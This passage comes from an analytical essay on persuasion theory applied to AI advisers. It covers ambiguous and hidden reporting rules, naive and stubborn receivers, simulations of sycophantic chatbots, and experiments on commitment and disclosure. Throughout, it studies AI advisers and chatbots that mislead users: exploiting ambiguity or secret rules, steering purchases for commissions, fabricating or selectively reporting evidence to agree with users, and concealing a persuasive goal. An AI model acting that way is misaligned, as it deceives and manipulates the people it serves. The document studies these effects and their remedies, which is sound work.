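Ambiguity can also give an adviser a reason to withhold information it would otherwise share. In the savings example, where the adviser wants the human to invest 0.1 more than the right share, a transparent adviser tells her the exact share. Beauchêne and colleagues show that the adviser can do better by dividing the range into equal bands and reporting only the band, in words that could mean either "at the very top of this band" or "anywhere in it". The human judges each amount by its worst case, so she invests two-thirds of the way up the band. The adviser does best with seven bands, which reduce its average loss from 0.010 to 0.0075 and raise the human's from 0 to about 0.002 (own arithmetic from their formulas).

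### If the human tosses a coin

The human can protect herself from rules A and B by randomising. If she earns 1 for a correct choice and acts with probability one half, she is right half the time whatever the state, so her expected payoff is 0.5 at every posterior. Any other probability would earn her less than 0.5 under one of the two rules. She therefore acts half the time, and the adviser would have done better with a public rule.

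But rules A and B suit a human who never randomises. If she does randomise, the adviser can use a different set of rules to get her to act in close to 80 percent of cases. In about 60 cases out of 100, it sends a message that leaves her belief at 0.5 or above under every rule, and she acts. In the other 40, it sends a message that means "bad" under the rule in force but "good" under another rule on the list. She tosses her coin and acts in 20 of them (own arithmetic, applying the main theorem in Beauchêne and colleagues).

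This count is correct only for the rule that favours the adviser. Under the other rule the human acts less often, and an adviser that also judges by the worst case would use that lower figure. Beauchêne and colleagues solve the problem with *synonyms*, which are different messages that leave the human with the same set of posteriors. The adviser doubles its vocabulary, and the draw from the urn decides which half follows the favourable rule. Nearly all messages come from that half. The human can't tell the halves apart, so she acts nearly 80 percent of the time whatever the draw.

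Cheng (2021), in *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion*, shows that ambiguous persuasion is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian persuasion with distorted payoffs. The graphs used for a transparent adviser therefore still apply, and the adviser's best result is the height of a concave envelope.

### If the message is a clue to the rule

Updating under each rule separately ignores some evidence. Message 1 arrives in 2/9 of cases under rule A and 7/9 under rule B, so its arrival suggests that rule B applies. If the human keeps only the rule that made the message more likely, she assumes rule B after message 1 and rule A after message 2. Her belief is 0.1 both times, and she declines.

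This habit also lets the adviser mislead her in a different way. The adviser can announce the 3/7 rule together with a copy in which "act" and "decline" have swapped meanings. Each message then has a 60 percent chance of being sent under the rule that makes it favourable and a 40 percent chance under the other. She adopts the favourable rule, arrives at a belief of 0.5 and acts. With the original payoffs, which had protected her before, she now acts every time and loses 0.4 per decision (own arithmetic). Beauchêne and colleagues also find cases in which an adviser gains from ambiguity only if the human updates in this way.

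### Choosing a plan before the message arrives

Cheng (2020), another paper titled *Ambiguous Persuasion*, keeps the maxmin human but changes when she decides. Before any message arrives, she sees the list of rules and chooses how she will respond to each possible message. If the rules are A and B and a correct choice is worth 1, she has four simple plans.

| Plan | How often she is right under rule A | Under rule B | Worst case |
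|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Always decline | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Act after message 1 only | 92% | 8% | 8% |
| Act after message 2 only | 8% | 92% | 8% |

*Own arithmetic.*

She chooses to decline every time, and she can't do better by randomising. The adviser's ambiguous rule now never gets her to act, although a public rule would have got her to act 60 percent of the time.

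An equally cautious person can thus make opposite decisions before and after hearing a message. Declining looks dangerous after message 1 because rule A might apply, and after message 2 because rule B might apply. By responding to each message separately, she guards against both dangers, even though only one rule can be in force. Economists call her *dynamically inconsistent* because she doesn't carry out the plan she would have chosen beforehand.

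Cheng proves that if both sides judge by the worst case and the human keeps to her plan, no ambiguous set of rules gives the adviser more than its best public rule. The proof uses the minimax theorem. If a plan is best against a set of rules, it is also best against some single rule in the set, provided the set includes mixtures of its members. If the adviser published that single rule, the human could follow the same plan, and the adviser would do at least as well as in its worst case under the ambiguous set. For rules A and B, the single rule is an even mixture of the two, which sends each message half the time in both states, so the message gives her no information about the state.

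A later note, *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025), extends the result to a human and an adviser who share an ambiguous prior, for problems with two states and two actions.

### The dispute over consistency

Beauchêne and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They show that if the adviser may use only sets of rules under which any human would act consistently, every message must produce a single posterior, and the gain from ambiguity disappears. They consider this requirement too strict and propose a weaker one, that the human be willing to listen. If she gains from the adviser's best public rule, and ambiguity can help the adviser at all, then some ambiguous set of rules helps the adviser while leaving her no worse off than if she hadn't listened.

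The human in the running example gains nothing from the best public rule, so this result doesn't cover her. She gets 1 for a correct choice and is right 70 percent of the time without advice, and she would refuse to listen if she expected to do worse with it. This means her wrong actions can't outnumber her right ones, so the 60 percent limit applies again.

*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) defends the original result by changing what the human believes at the start. If her beliefs about states and messages form a *rectangular* set, one that allows every combination of possible posteriors and message frequencies, then the actions she chooses after each message are also the ones she would plan in advance. In the running example, however, she would have to give up her prior of 0.3 and think, before any message, that the chance of a good state could be anything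 from 0.1 to 1.

Which account is right depends on how people behave. Cheng cites a laboratory experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) in which most subjects chose the action that was best as a plan made in advance. Ambiguity seems most likely to work on people who read an AI adviser's message without having thought about it beforehand, and it poses little risk to those who have already decided how they will use the advice.

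### When ambiguity can help both sides

Maxmin choice is an extreme form of caution. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) studies a human who is less cautious and keeps to her plan. She and the adviser put the same weights on the possible rules, but she dislikes plans whose payoff varies a lot from one rule to another. The paper finds that the adviser can still gain from ambiguity, though for a different reason.

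In their example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, which are equally likely to be weak or healthy. An investor has three options, here called cautious, bold and speculative.

| | Banks are weak | Banks are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious investment | Both get 1 | Both get 0 |
| Bold investment | Both get −1 | Both get 2 |
| Speculation | Regulator −4, investor 2 | Both get −4 |

The investor speculates if she thinks the probability that the banks are healthy is below 1/5. The regulator would like to tell her everything except that the banks are weak. Its best public test reports "healthy" for three-quarters of healthy banks and "doubtful" for the remaining quarter and all weak banks. After "doubtful", she puts the probability that the banks are healthy at exactly 1/5, so she makes the cautious investment. The regulator and the investor each get 1.25 on average.

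Suppose a third party picks between a test that reveals the truth and one that always reports "doubtful". If the investor invests boldly after "healthy" and cautiously after "doubtful", both sides get 1.5 under the truthful test and 0.5 under the uninformative one. An investor indifferent to ambiguity would follow this plan only if the truthful test had a weight of at most 75 percent. With a higher weight, "doubtful" would be strong enough evidence of weak banks to make her speculate.

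An investor who dislikes ambiguity acts as if the empty test, under which speculation would go badly, were more likely than it is. With the degree of aversion that Cheng and colleagues assume, the regulator can raise the weight of the truthful test to 78 percent. The regulator's average payoff then rises to 1.28 (own arithmetic), and the investor is better off too. The regulator would gain more if the investor were more averse to ambiguity.

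This works only because both sides prefer the truthful test when the investor follows the advice. If they ranked the two tests differently, her caution would make her give more weight to the test that is worse for her and better for the regulator, so a smaller share of that test would be enough to make her stop following the advice. Cheng and colleagues prove that an adviser can't gain from ambiguity unless some rule the human would follow is a mixture of two rules that both sides rank in the same order. The adviser's own aversion to ambiguity must also be finite, though it can be greater than the human's.

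The adviser never gains from ambiguity when the human can only act or decline. To gain, it needs a rule informative enough that she benefits from following the advice, even though she would depart from it if she knew the rule. With two actions, any response that isn't the best one either ignores the message or does the opposite of what it warrants, and more information can't make either worthwhile. The human in the running example is therefore safe under both sets of payoffs, as long as she keeps to her plan.

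Gains from ambiguity are common when the human has three or more actions to choose from. Cheng and colleagues consider a seller who offers several products to a buyer who will otherwise buy nothing. She buys a product only if her confidence that it is the best one for her reaches a threshold above one half. If this threshold and her potential gains and losses are the same for every product, and the prior is low enough, a seller who is neutral towards ambiguity gains from using it whenever one product earns the seller more than another. An AI shopping assistant that receives unequal commissions could fit this description.

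The inconsistent human in Beauchêne and colleagues' model can respond in the opposite way to the same seller. If buying nothing is her safe option, ambiguity never helps the seller, however large the difference in commissions. If one of the products is the safe option, ambiguity helps the seller once the human is averse enough to ambiguity. Whether vague advice threatens a particular user therefore depends on how that user decides, as well as on what the adviser earns.

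The adviser must also make its announcement before it knows which rule will apply. An adviser that already knew could publish its best unambiguous rule instead, so it would agree to the ambiguous set only if the rule it had drawn served it at least as well. Cheng and colleagues show that the adviser then gains nothing from ambiguity if the human keeps to her plan. A developer is in this position if it lists three possible versions of its model and knows which one it has deployed. To gain from the ambiguity, it would have to let someone else choose the version and learn the choice only after making its announcement.

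## A human who takes a hidden adviser at its word

A human who takes a hidden adviser at its word can be certain about which rule it uses and be wrong, whereas a human who reads an ambiguous adviser's list of rules knows that she can't tell which one is in use. If the human in the running example trusts a hidden adviser to use the 3/7 rule but it always says "act", the message raises her belief to 0.5 when it should stay at 0.3. She then acts every time and loses 0.4 per decision.

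### Where Bayes plausibility fails

Posteriors average to the prior when the frequency of each message and the belief it produces both come from the same rule. Here they come from two different rules. The human's average belief is the sum, over all messages, of

P(m under the actual rule) × P(good given m, under the conjectured rule)

| Message | How often she expects it | How often it arrives | Her belief after it | Correct belief |
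|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Act" | 60% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Decline" | 40% | 0% | 0 | – |

*Own arithmetic.*

Her beliefs should average 0.3, and they would if the adviser sent messages at the frequencies she expects, but at the actual frequencies they average 0.5. She applies Bayes' rule correctly but never receives the bad news that should balance the good news. She can't detect this from a single message, because an adviser following the 3/7 rule would also say "act" most of the time.

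Too much suspicion shifts her average belief the other way. If the adviser is completely honest but she thinks it says "act" in half of bad cases, hearing "act" raises her belief only to 0.46. She therefore never acts and misses a gain of 0.3, and her beliefs average 0.14 (own arithmetic).

### How many believers make secrecy pay

Suppose a share λ of the audience believes the adviser follows the 3/7 rule, and everyone else knows that it always says "act". Only the believers act, so the opaque adviser gets action in a share λ of cases, compared with 60 percent for a transparent adviser. Secrecy therefore helps the adviser only if λ exceeds 60 percent.

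A cleverer hidden rule wouldn't help the adviser. Under any hidden rule, all its messages must lead to action at the same rate. Those who see through the adviser decline after at least one message, so the rate for that message, and therefore for every message, is at most λ.

For priors below 0.5, the threshold is twice the prior. It is 20 percent when one proposal in ten is good and 80 percent when four in ten are. The adviser therefore has the strongest incentive for secrecy when most proposals are bad. Believers also lose the most then, with a loss of 0.8 per decision at a prior of 0.1 (own arithmetic).

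These figures assume that λ stays fixed, meaning nobody learns from bad experiences or hears a warning, and that being exposed does not hurt the adviser later. They also assume that publishing the rule would correct the believers. If believers never read the published rule, the adviser could announce "always act" and still get λ.

The last assumption is that the adviser can't tell the two groups apart. If it could, as a chat assistant might, it would say "act" to every believer and show the others a binding 3/7 rule, for a total of λ + 0.6(1 − λ). That total exceeds 0.6 if there are any believers.

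### Inflated language

An adviser can vary how much it exaggerates when its messages lie on a scale, but not when it has only two messages. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) examines how far an adviser will exaggerate when some of its audience takes its words literally. In the model, the adviser addresses a crowd and cares about its average response. In equilibrium, the sophisticated members know the adviser's rule for choosing messages, while the naive ones believe whatever number they hear.

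Suppose a stock analyst wants the market's average estimate of a share to be $2 above its true value, and a quarter of investors are naive. In equilibrium, the analyst adds $2 ÷ 0.25 = $8 to the true value. If the share is worth $50, the analyst says $58. Sophisticated investors subtract $8 and arrive at $50, while naive ones believe $58, so the average estimate is $52, as the analyst wanted. A higher number would push the average above $52, so the analyst has no reason to exaggerate further.

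The exaggeration equals the bias divided by the proportion of investors who are naive, so it grows as naive investors become rarer. If 5 percent are naive, it is $40. The analyst hits the target whatever the proportion, whereas an analyst whose rule everyone knew would leave the average $2 short. Secrecy therefore helps the analyst however few believers there are, without the 60 percent threshold of the running example. A believer in that example can only act, but a few investors who believe a large enough exaggeration can make up for many sceptics. The result requires a scale with no upper limit and believers who accept any number on it. If 1 percent were naive, the analyst would have to claim that a $50 stock is worth $250, which even naive investors would probably not believe.

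An adviser that talks to one person, who may or may not be naive, is in a weaker position. With squared losses and no limits on the scale, it still adds the bias divided by the chance of naivety. But it now misses its target of $52 by $2 with a sophisticated investor and by $6 with a naive one. Its average squared loss is 12, compared with 4 under a public rule. In this setting, secrecy helps the adviser only if the chance of naivety is above one half (own arithmetic).

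Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing a false belief through communication and exploiting it, so leaving someone with an imprecise but correct belief doesn't count. The transparent adviser therefore deceives nobody by using the 3/7 rule, while the analyst deceives only the naive. Kartik and colleagues use this distinction to explain why the law might have to force banks to separate research from investment banking. If every investor were sophisticated, a bank would want the separation for itself, because its bias would only make its advice less informative. When some investors are naive, the bank profits from its bias and may not separate the two unless it has to.

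### When educating the credulous backfires

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) puts an upper limit on the scale. The savings example has such a limit, since the right share to invest lies between 0 and 1. The adviser in that example wants the human to invest 0.1 more than the right share. If half of its clients are naive, it reports the right share plus 0.2. It can't do this near the top of the scale, because the message would exceed 1. In one equilibrium, it reveals each share up to 0.76 by reporting it with 0.2 added, and says "1" for every higher share.

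| | Sophisticated human's average loss | Naive human's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, nobody naive | 0.031 | – | 0.041 |
| Hidden rule, half naive | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Transparent rule | 0 | – | 0.010 |

*Own arithmetic, from the equilibrium conditions in Ottaviani and Squintani.*

Sophisticated clients do far better when other clients are naive. The adviser has to limit its exaggeration, because otherwise naive clients would invest more than even the adviser wants. That limit lets sophisticated clients decode its numbers. If all the naive clients became suspicious, their average loss would fall only from 0.035 to 0.031, while the average loss of the clients who were already sophisticated would rise from 0.001 to 0.031.

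Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating naive people can reduce how much information gets through, and that measures to reduce the adviser's bias don't have this drawback. This depends on the adviser and the human wanting nearly the same thing. In the running example, the adviser wants action in every state, so the presence of believers gives it no reason to restrain its claims. Each believer who learns the truth avoids a loss of 0.4 per decision without making anyone else worse off.

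Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds advisers who always tell the truth. A sophisticated human may then respond to a stronger claim with a more moderate action. As honest advisers and naive humans both become very rare, the outcome approaches the most informative equilibrium of ordinary cheap talk, but only the top messages remain in use, so "low" and "high" reports would both be worded as superlatives. Even a slight chance of honesty or credulity can therefore steer the two sides away from babbling.

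An adviser might also try to make the human more likely to take it literally. In *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, Zhou (2022) models an adviser that can pay to do this. The human can benefit if she sees how much the adviser has spent, but if she can't see the spending, the adviser no longer reveals everything to her.

### A wrong prior and a known rule

A human who knows the adviser's rule exactly can still lose by following its advice if her prior is wrong. Suppose she thinks 30 percent of proposals are good, but the true figure, which the adviser knows, is 10 percent. The adviser publishes the 3/7 rule and follows it. When it recommends "act", she believes the proposal has a 0.5 chance of being good, so she acts, but the correct probability is 0.21. She acts 49 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.29 per decision. If the true figure were 50 percent, the same rule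 would lead her to act 71 percent of the time and gain an average of 0.29 per decision (own arithmetic).

From the adviser's point of view, her beliefs no longer average to her prior, but to 0.24 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that this departure follows a fixed formula. With two states, her posterior odds always equal the adviser's posterior odds multiplied by the ratio of her prior odds to the adviser's. The formula doesn't include the reporting rule, so anyone who knew both priors could work out her belief from the adviser's without having seen the rule, provided that both sides agreed on what it was. With a hidden rule they may not agree, and then there is no fixed relation between the two beliefs.

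Alonso and Câmara treat the disagreement as open and don't assume either side is right. They find that disagreement gives an adviser a new reason to persuade, even when the human is already more enthusiastic than the adviser thinks is warranted. In their example, the adviser is a politician and the human is a bureaucrat, who works on her project with an effort equal to the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat gives these probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects only 1.1.

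The politician expects his average effort to fall to 1.1 if she runs a test that reveals the benefit. But she can instead run a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he concludes that the benefit is probably 2, and his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result has a 90 percent chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives that result a 60 percent chance, so he expects his average effort to stay at 1.7.

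### A human who moves only part of the way

People may also give an adviser's message less weight than it deserves. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a human who moves only a fraction *a* of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

her belief = a × correct posterior + (1 − a) × prior

In the running example, she acts only if her belief that the state is good reaches 0.5, so the correct posterior must be at least 0.3 + 0.2/*a*. The best public rule then gets her to act in 3*a* ÷ (3*a* + 2) of cases. If *a* is below 2/7, she doesn't act even when given proof that the state is good.

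| Fraction of the way she moves | Correct posterior needed | How often she acts | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 55% | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43% | +0.17 |
| 2/7 | 1 | 30% | +0.30 |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 0% | 0 |

*Own arithmetic from the formulas in Pan and colleagues.*

Stubbornness helps her up to a point, because the adviser has to send fewer false recommendations to persuade her. At 2/7, the adviser has to be completely honest. Her beliefs still average to her prior, since moving half as far in every case halves both the upward and downward shifts. Pan and colleagues show that persuasion by a public rule never leaves such a person worse off than no persuasion.

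When the adviser's rule is hidden, the human's protection depends on what she thinks the rule is. If she believes it is the 3/7 rule, any under-reaction keeps her belief that the state is good below 0.5 after "act", so she declines. If she takes "act" as proof that the state is good, she is safe only when *a* is below 2/7 (own arithmetic).

An adviser that doesn't know *a* can learn it from what the human does over many rounds. The adviser loses a few actions if its rule is slightly too honest, but all of them if the rule is slightly too dishonest. Pan and colleagues' method therefore starts with a rule honest enough to work on anyone who can be persuaded, and makes it less honest in small steps. When a recommendation fails, the method returns to the last rule that worked and continues in much smaller steps. Its total shortfall against an adviser that knew *a* from the start grows only with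 the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no method can do better. A human with *a* = 0.5 would gain 0.30 per decision at first and eventually about 0.17.

The adviser can also overcome the human's stubbornness by repeating a proof, although a perfect Bayesian would ignore the repetition. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), people with biased updating receive signals one after another, and repeated proof eventually convinces them. If *a* is 0.2, a first proof that the state is good raises the human's belief from 0.3 to 0.44, and she still declines to act. Seeing the same proof again raises her belief to 0.55, and she acts (own arithmetic).

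### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Some AI systems mislead without favouring any particular action. A *sycophantic* chatbot, for example, tends to agree with whatever its user says. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who talks to such a chatbot and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The user is choosing between a true and a false claim, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous", and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. In every round she states one, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth, and reports one. With probability π it reports whatever best supports the claim she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and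 reports it truthfully. She believes it always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes more than 99 percent sure of one side once it has 12 more reports than the other (own arithmetic). Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of π.

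With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even when π was 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations when π was 1. At that level, she hears only her own opinions repeated back to her, and the claim she ends up believing depends on which one she happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π above 0.

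Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One limits the chatbot to true statements, so it can only choose which piece of evidence to report. The other warns the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She then starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and estimates it during the conversation.

| | User who trusts the chatbot | User who has had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that may invent evidence | Spirals rise with π, up to 50% | Far fewer, but above the impartial level for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
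| Chatbot that reports only true evidence | Fewer, but still rising with π | Fewer again, but above the impartial level for π of 0.2 or more |

*Results from Chandra and colleagues.*

Neither remedy removes the effect, even when the two are combined. For a user who has been warned, the truthful chatbot is more dangerous than the one that makes things up, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to notice than repeated fabrications.

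In the simulation, true statements can mislead her. When she voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64 percent of the time, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. An impartial chatbot's report would support the false claim 40 percent of the time. Once her belief in the false claim passes 71 percent, the sycophant's next true report is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. If the chatbot can invent evidence, this tipping point is 50 percent. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time. At those rates, the tipping point is between 54 and 60 percent if the chatbot can invent evidence, and between 80 and 92 percent if it cannot (own arithmetic).

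The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some care, because the trusting user is certain of something false about the chatbot, and no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. The human who believes in the 3/7 rule is in the same position. The warned user has a correct model of the chatbot, so when she is 99 percent sure of something, she is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. Averaged over all the levels of π she considers possible, spirals can therefore happen in at most one conversation in 99 (own arithmetic). In this model, then, a warning prevents most spirals, though as Chandra and colleagues point out, even a small rate can affect many people if a chatbot has a billion users.

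A sycophantic adviser can also do harm without changing the average belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, assume that the chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's stated hypothesis were true. The user states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it, so the examples arrive with the frequencies she expects. Her beliefs therefore average to her prior, even though she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its examples. Each user grows more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

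Suppose people with the running example's prior of 0.3 talk to such a chatbot for a long time. Whether or not the proposal is good, about 30 percent of them become sure that it is good and the rest become sure that it is bad. Those who are sure it is good act, and they are wrong 70 percent of the time, so the average loss across everyone is 0.12 per decision (own arithmetic). Without the chatbot, they would all have declined and lost nothing.

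## Experiments on people who cannot see the sender's rule

In theory, a human who cannot see the adviser's rule either sees through the adviser or believes what it says. Experiments can show which is closer to how people behave. Fréchette and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the running example, and varied the adviser's credibility.

### A game with three balls

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and one ball is drawn at random. One participant plays the adviser, and another, the guesser, plays the human who receives the advice. The guesser earns $2 for naming the right colour. The adviser earns $2 whenever the guess is red, even if the ball is blue. This is nearly the same as the running example, with "guess red" in place of "act" and a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3.

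The adviser first sets a public rule for how often it will send "red", "blue" or a blank message for each ball colour. It then sees the ball and can secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the public rule with probability 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised rule. The guesser knows this probability and the public rule, but never sees the revision.

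Fréchette and colleagues also varied whether messages were verifiable. In half the treatments, the adviser could send any message about any ball. In the other half, it could send "red" only for a red ball and "blue" only for a blue one, though it could always send a blank message.

Each of the 384 participants, all undergraduates at New York University, took part in one of six treatments and kept the same role for 25 rounds. Their partners changed at random, and they learned the full outcome after every round. The main results come from the last ten rounds, after participants had time to learn the game.

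### Why commitment should have opposite effects

When messages are unverifiable, more commitment should mean more information. In the running example, this is because an adviser that is free to revise will call every ball "red". At 20 percent credibility, the guesser should guess blue whatever she hears, and persuasion becomes possible only at 50 percent. With full commitment, the adviser's best rule is to call every red ball and half the blue ones "red", and the guesser then guesses red two-thirds of the time.

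When messages are verifiable and the adviser has no commitment, unravelling reveals the colour of every ball. An adviser with full commitment can prevent this by announcing that it will send a blank for every red ball and for half the blue ones. After a blank, the human believes the ball is red with probability 0.5, and she guesses red. She learns less than she would from an adviser with no commitment.

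At 80 percent credibility, the verifiable case is slightly more complicated. An adviser that gets to revise will prove that a red ball is red, so fewer of the blanks come from red balls. To keep blanks persuasive, its public rule has to admit to three-quarters of the blue balls instead of half. (The game has several equilibria, and these predictions assume that an adviser with a red ball says so whenever this costs it nothing.)

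### What the advisers did

Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the advisers' messages were by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from those messages. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless for guessing, and 1 means they revealed the colour.

| Credibility | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed |
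|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

*Averages reported by Fréchette and colleagues.*

Both trends went in the predicted direction but were weaker than predicted. As credibility increased from 20 to 100 percent, unverifiable messages became more informative by 68 percent of the predicted amount, and verifiable ones became less informative by only 26 percent of the predicted amount. With full commitment, the two kinds of message should have been equally informative, but verifiable ones were more than twice as informative. For a guesser with an unreliable adviser and unverifiable messages, making the messages verifiable would help far more than making the adviser keep its word.

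On average, advisers understood why they might want to break a promise. At 80 percent credibility with unverifiable messages, their public rules scored 0.43, but their secret revisions scored 0.02. With verifiable messages, their revisions were more open than their public rules, and the score rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

The advisers' most important error was choosing a public rule as if it were secret, which Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. In the unverifiable treatment with 80 percent credibility, 30 percent of the observed strategies were to call every ball red, even in the rule the guesser could read. Another 46 percent were close to the theory. In the matching verifiable treatment, 33 percent of strategies were commitment-blind, and advisers using them proved every red ball to be red. This mistake therefore reduces information when messages are unverifiable and increases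 it when they are verifiable. A statistical model that includes commitment-blind advisers and random errors on both sides reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap between the two kinds of message under full commitment.

The experiment doesn't show why advisers made this mistake. They may have misunderstood what commitment does or misjudged how guessers would respond. A company that tested different published policies on its users would probably notice that "always recommend" doesn't work, so commitment blindness may be less common among AI developers than among students.

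### Whether the guessers believed too much

Guessers relied less on the sender's public rule when credibility was low and the rule seldom applied. Under full commitment with unverifiable messages, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the rule made the message "red" convincing than when it didn't. At 20 percent credibility, the difference was only 6 points. For blank messages in the verifiable treatments, the difference similarly fell from 56 points to 14.

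Some guessers still seem to have trusted the word "red" too much. At 20 percent credibility with unverifiable messages, a guesser who expects the adviser to say "red" whenever it can revise should always guess blue. But when the public rule made "red" unconvincing, the rate of red guesses didn't differ significantly between 20 percent and full credibility. In Fréchette and colleagues' simpler version of the full-commitment game, with two messages and 70 other participants, guessers chose red 21 percent of the time after an unconvincing "red" and 5 percent of the time after an unconvincing "blue". If the rate was similar at 20 percent credibility, roughly a fifth to a quarter of guesses after "red" showed too much trust and cost the guesser about $0.67 each on average (own estimate). Earlier experiments on cheap talk also found receivers too trusting.

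When commitment was strong, guessers made the opposite error. In the simpler version, when the message "red" made a red ball at least as likely as a blue one, they guessed red only 62 percent of the time. Some guessed blue even when the evidence for red was nearly conclusive. Most guessers were still fairly systematic and guessed red once their belief in red passed a personal cutoff, but for many that cutoff was not 0.5, the one that would maximize their expected payoff.

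Because these guessers were hesitant, an adviser with full commitment and unverifiable messages would have done best to call a blue ball "red" about 37 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent in the theory (own arithmetic from an estimate in Fréchette and colleagues). A further treatment with 72 participants changed the payoffs so that a guesser needed to think red was at least 75 percent likely before choosing it. Advisers responded by sending more information, though the increase was again smaller than predicted.

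### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

Guessers in this experiment always knew what the adviser wanted, but someone who consults an AI system may not. Disclosure could mean telling that person that the adviser is an AI, what its motive is, or what its reasons are for the advice.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Their experiments varied who did the persuading and how quickly an AI could reply, but not how much people knew about the AI's motive or instructions, so they don't show how transparency affects persuasion.

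*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) varied whether people could see the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Three groups used the same chatbot. One saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions.

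Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly all participants who saw the label remembered it. But 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The label therefore gave them no new information, and a Bayesian wouldn't have responded to it either.

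### Telling people what the adviser wants

The group that saw the instructions moved by 6.3 points. This disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 9.3). People in this group wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure, and they reported arguing back more.

It is less clear which part of the disclosure had this effect. All three groups knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the first group had a strong clue to its motive. The instructions also revealed the chatbot's method and the order to conceal its goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design can't separate the effects of these disclosures. People might have reacted more to the concealment than to the motive.

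The result also does not show that disclosure made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because the experiment measured support for policies, which had no correct answer. If the chatbot's facts were true and relevant, people who discounted them may have ended up less well informed. In the three-ball game, by contrast, researchers can calculate a Bayesian's best guess after every message.

Disclosing a motive had a smaller effect in the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books and participants were not told, 61.2 percent chose one. When participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5 percent did.

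That 5.7-point difference is not statistically significant, but disclosure may still have had an effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1 point (own arithmetic from the reported standard errors). The two conditions also belong to separate studies, run in January and February 2026, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Even with the warning, people chose sponsored books far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance.

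The "Sponsored" label may have told shoppers too little about how the chatbot would persuade them. The two strategies that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them perfunctorily. A shopper who sees the label beside one book may distrust its description but still believe what the chatbot says about the others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read the instructions behind the whole conversation, which might explain the larger effect. But the two experiments also differed in subject, outcome and stakes, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

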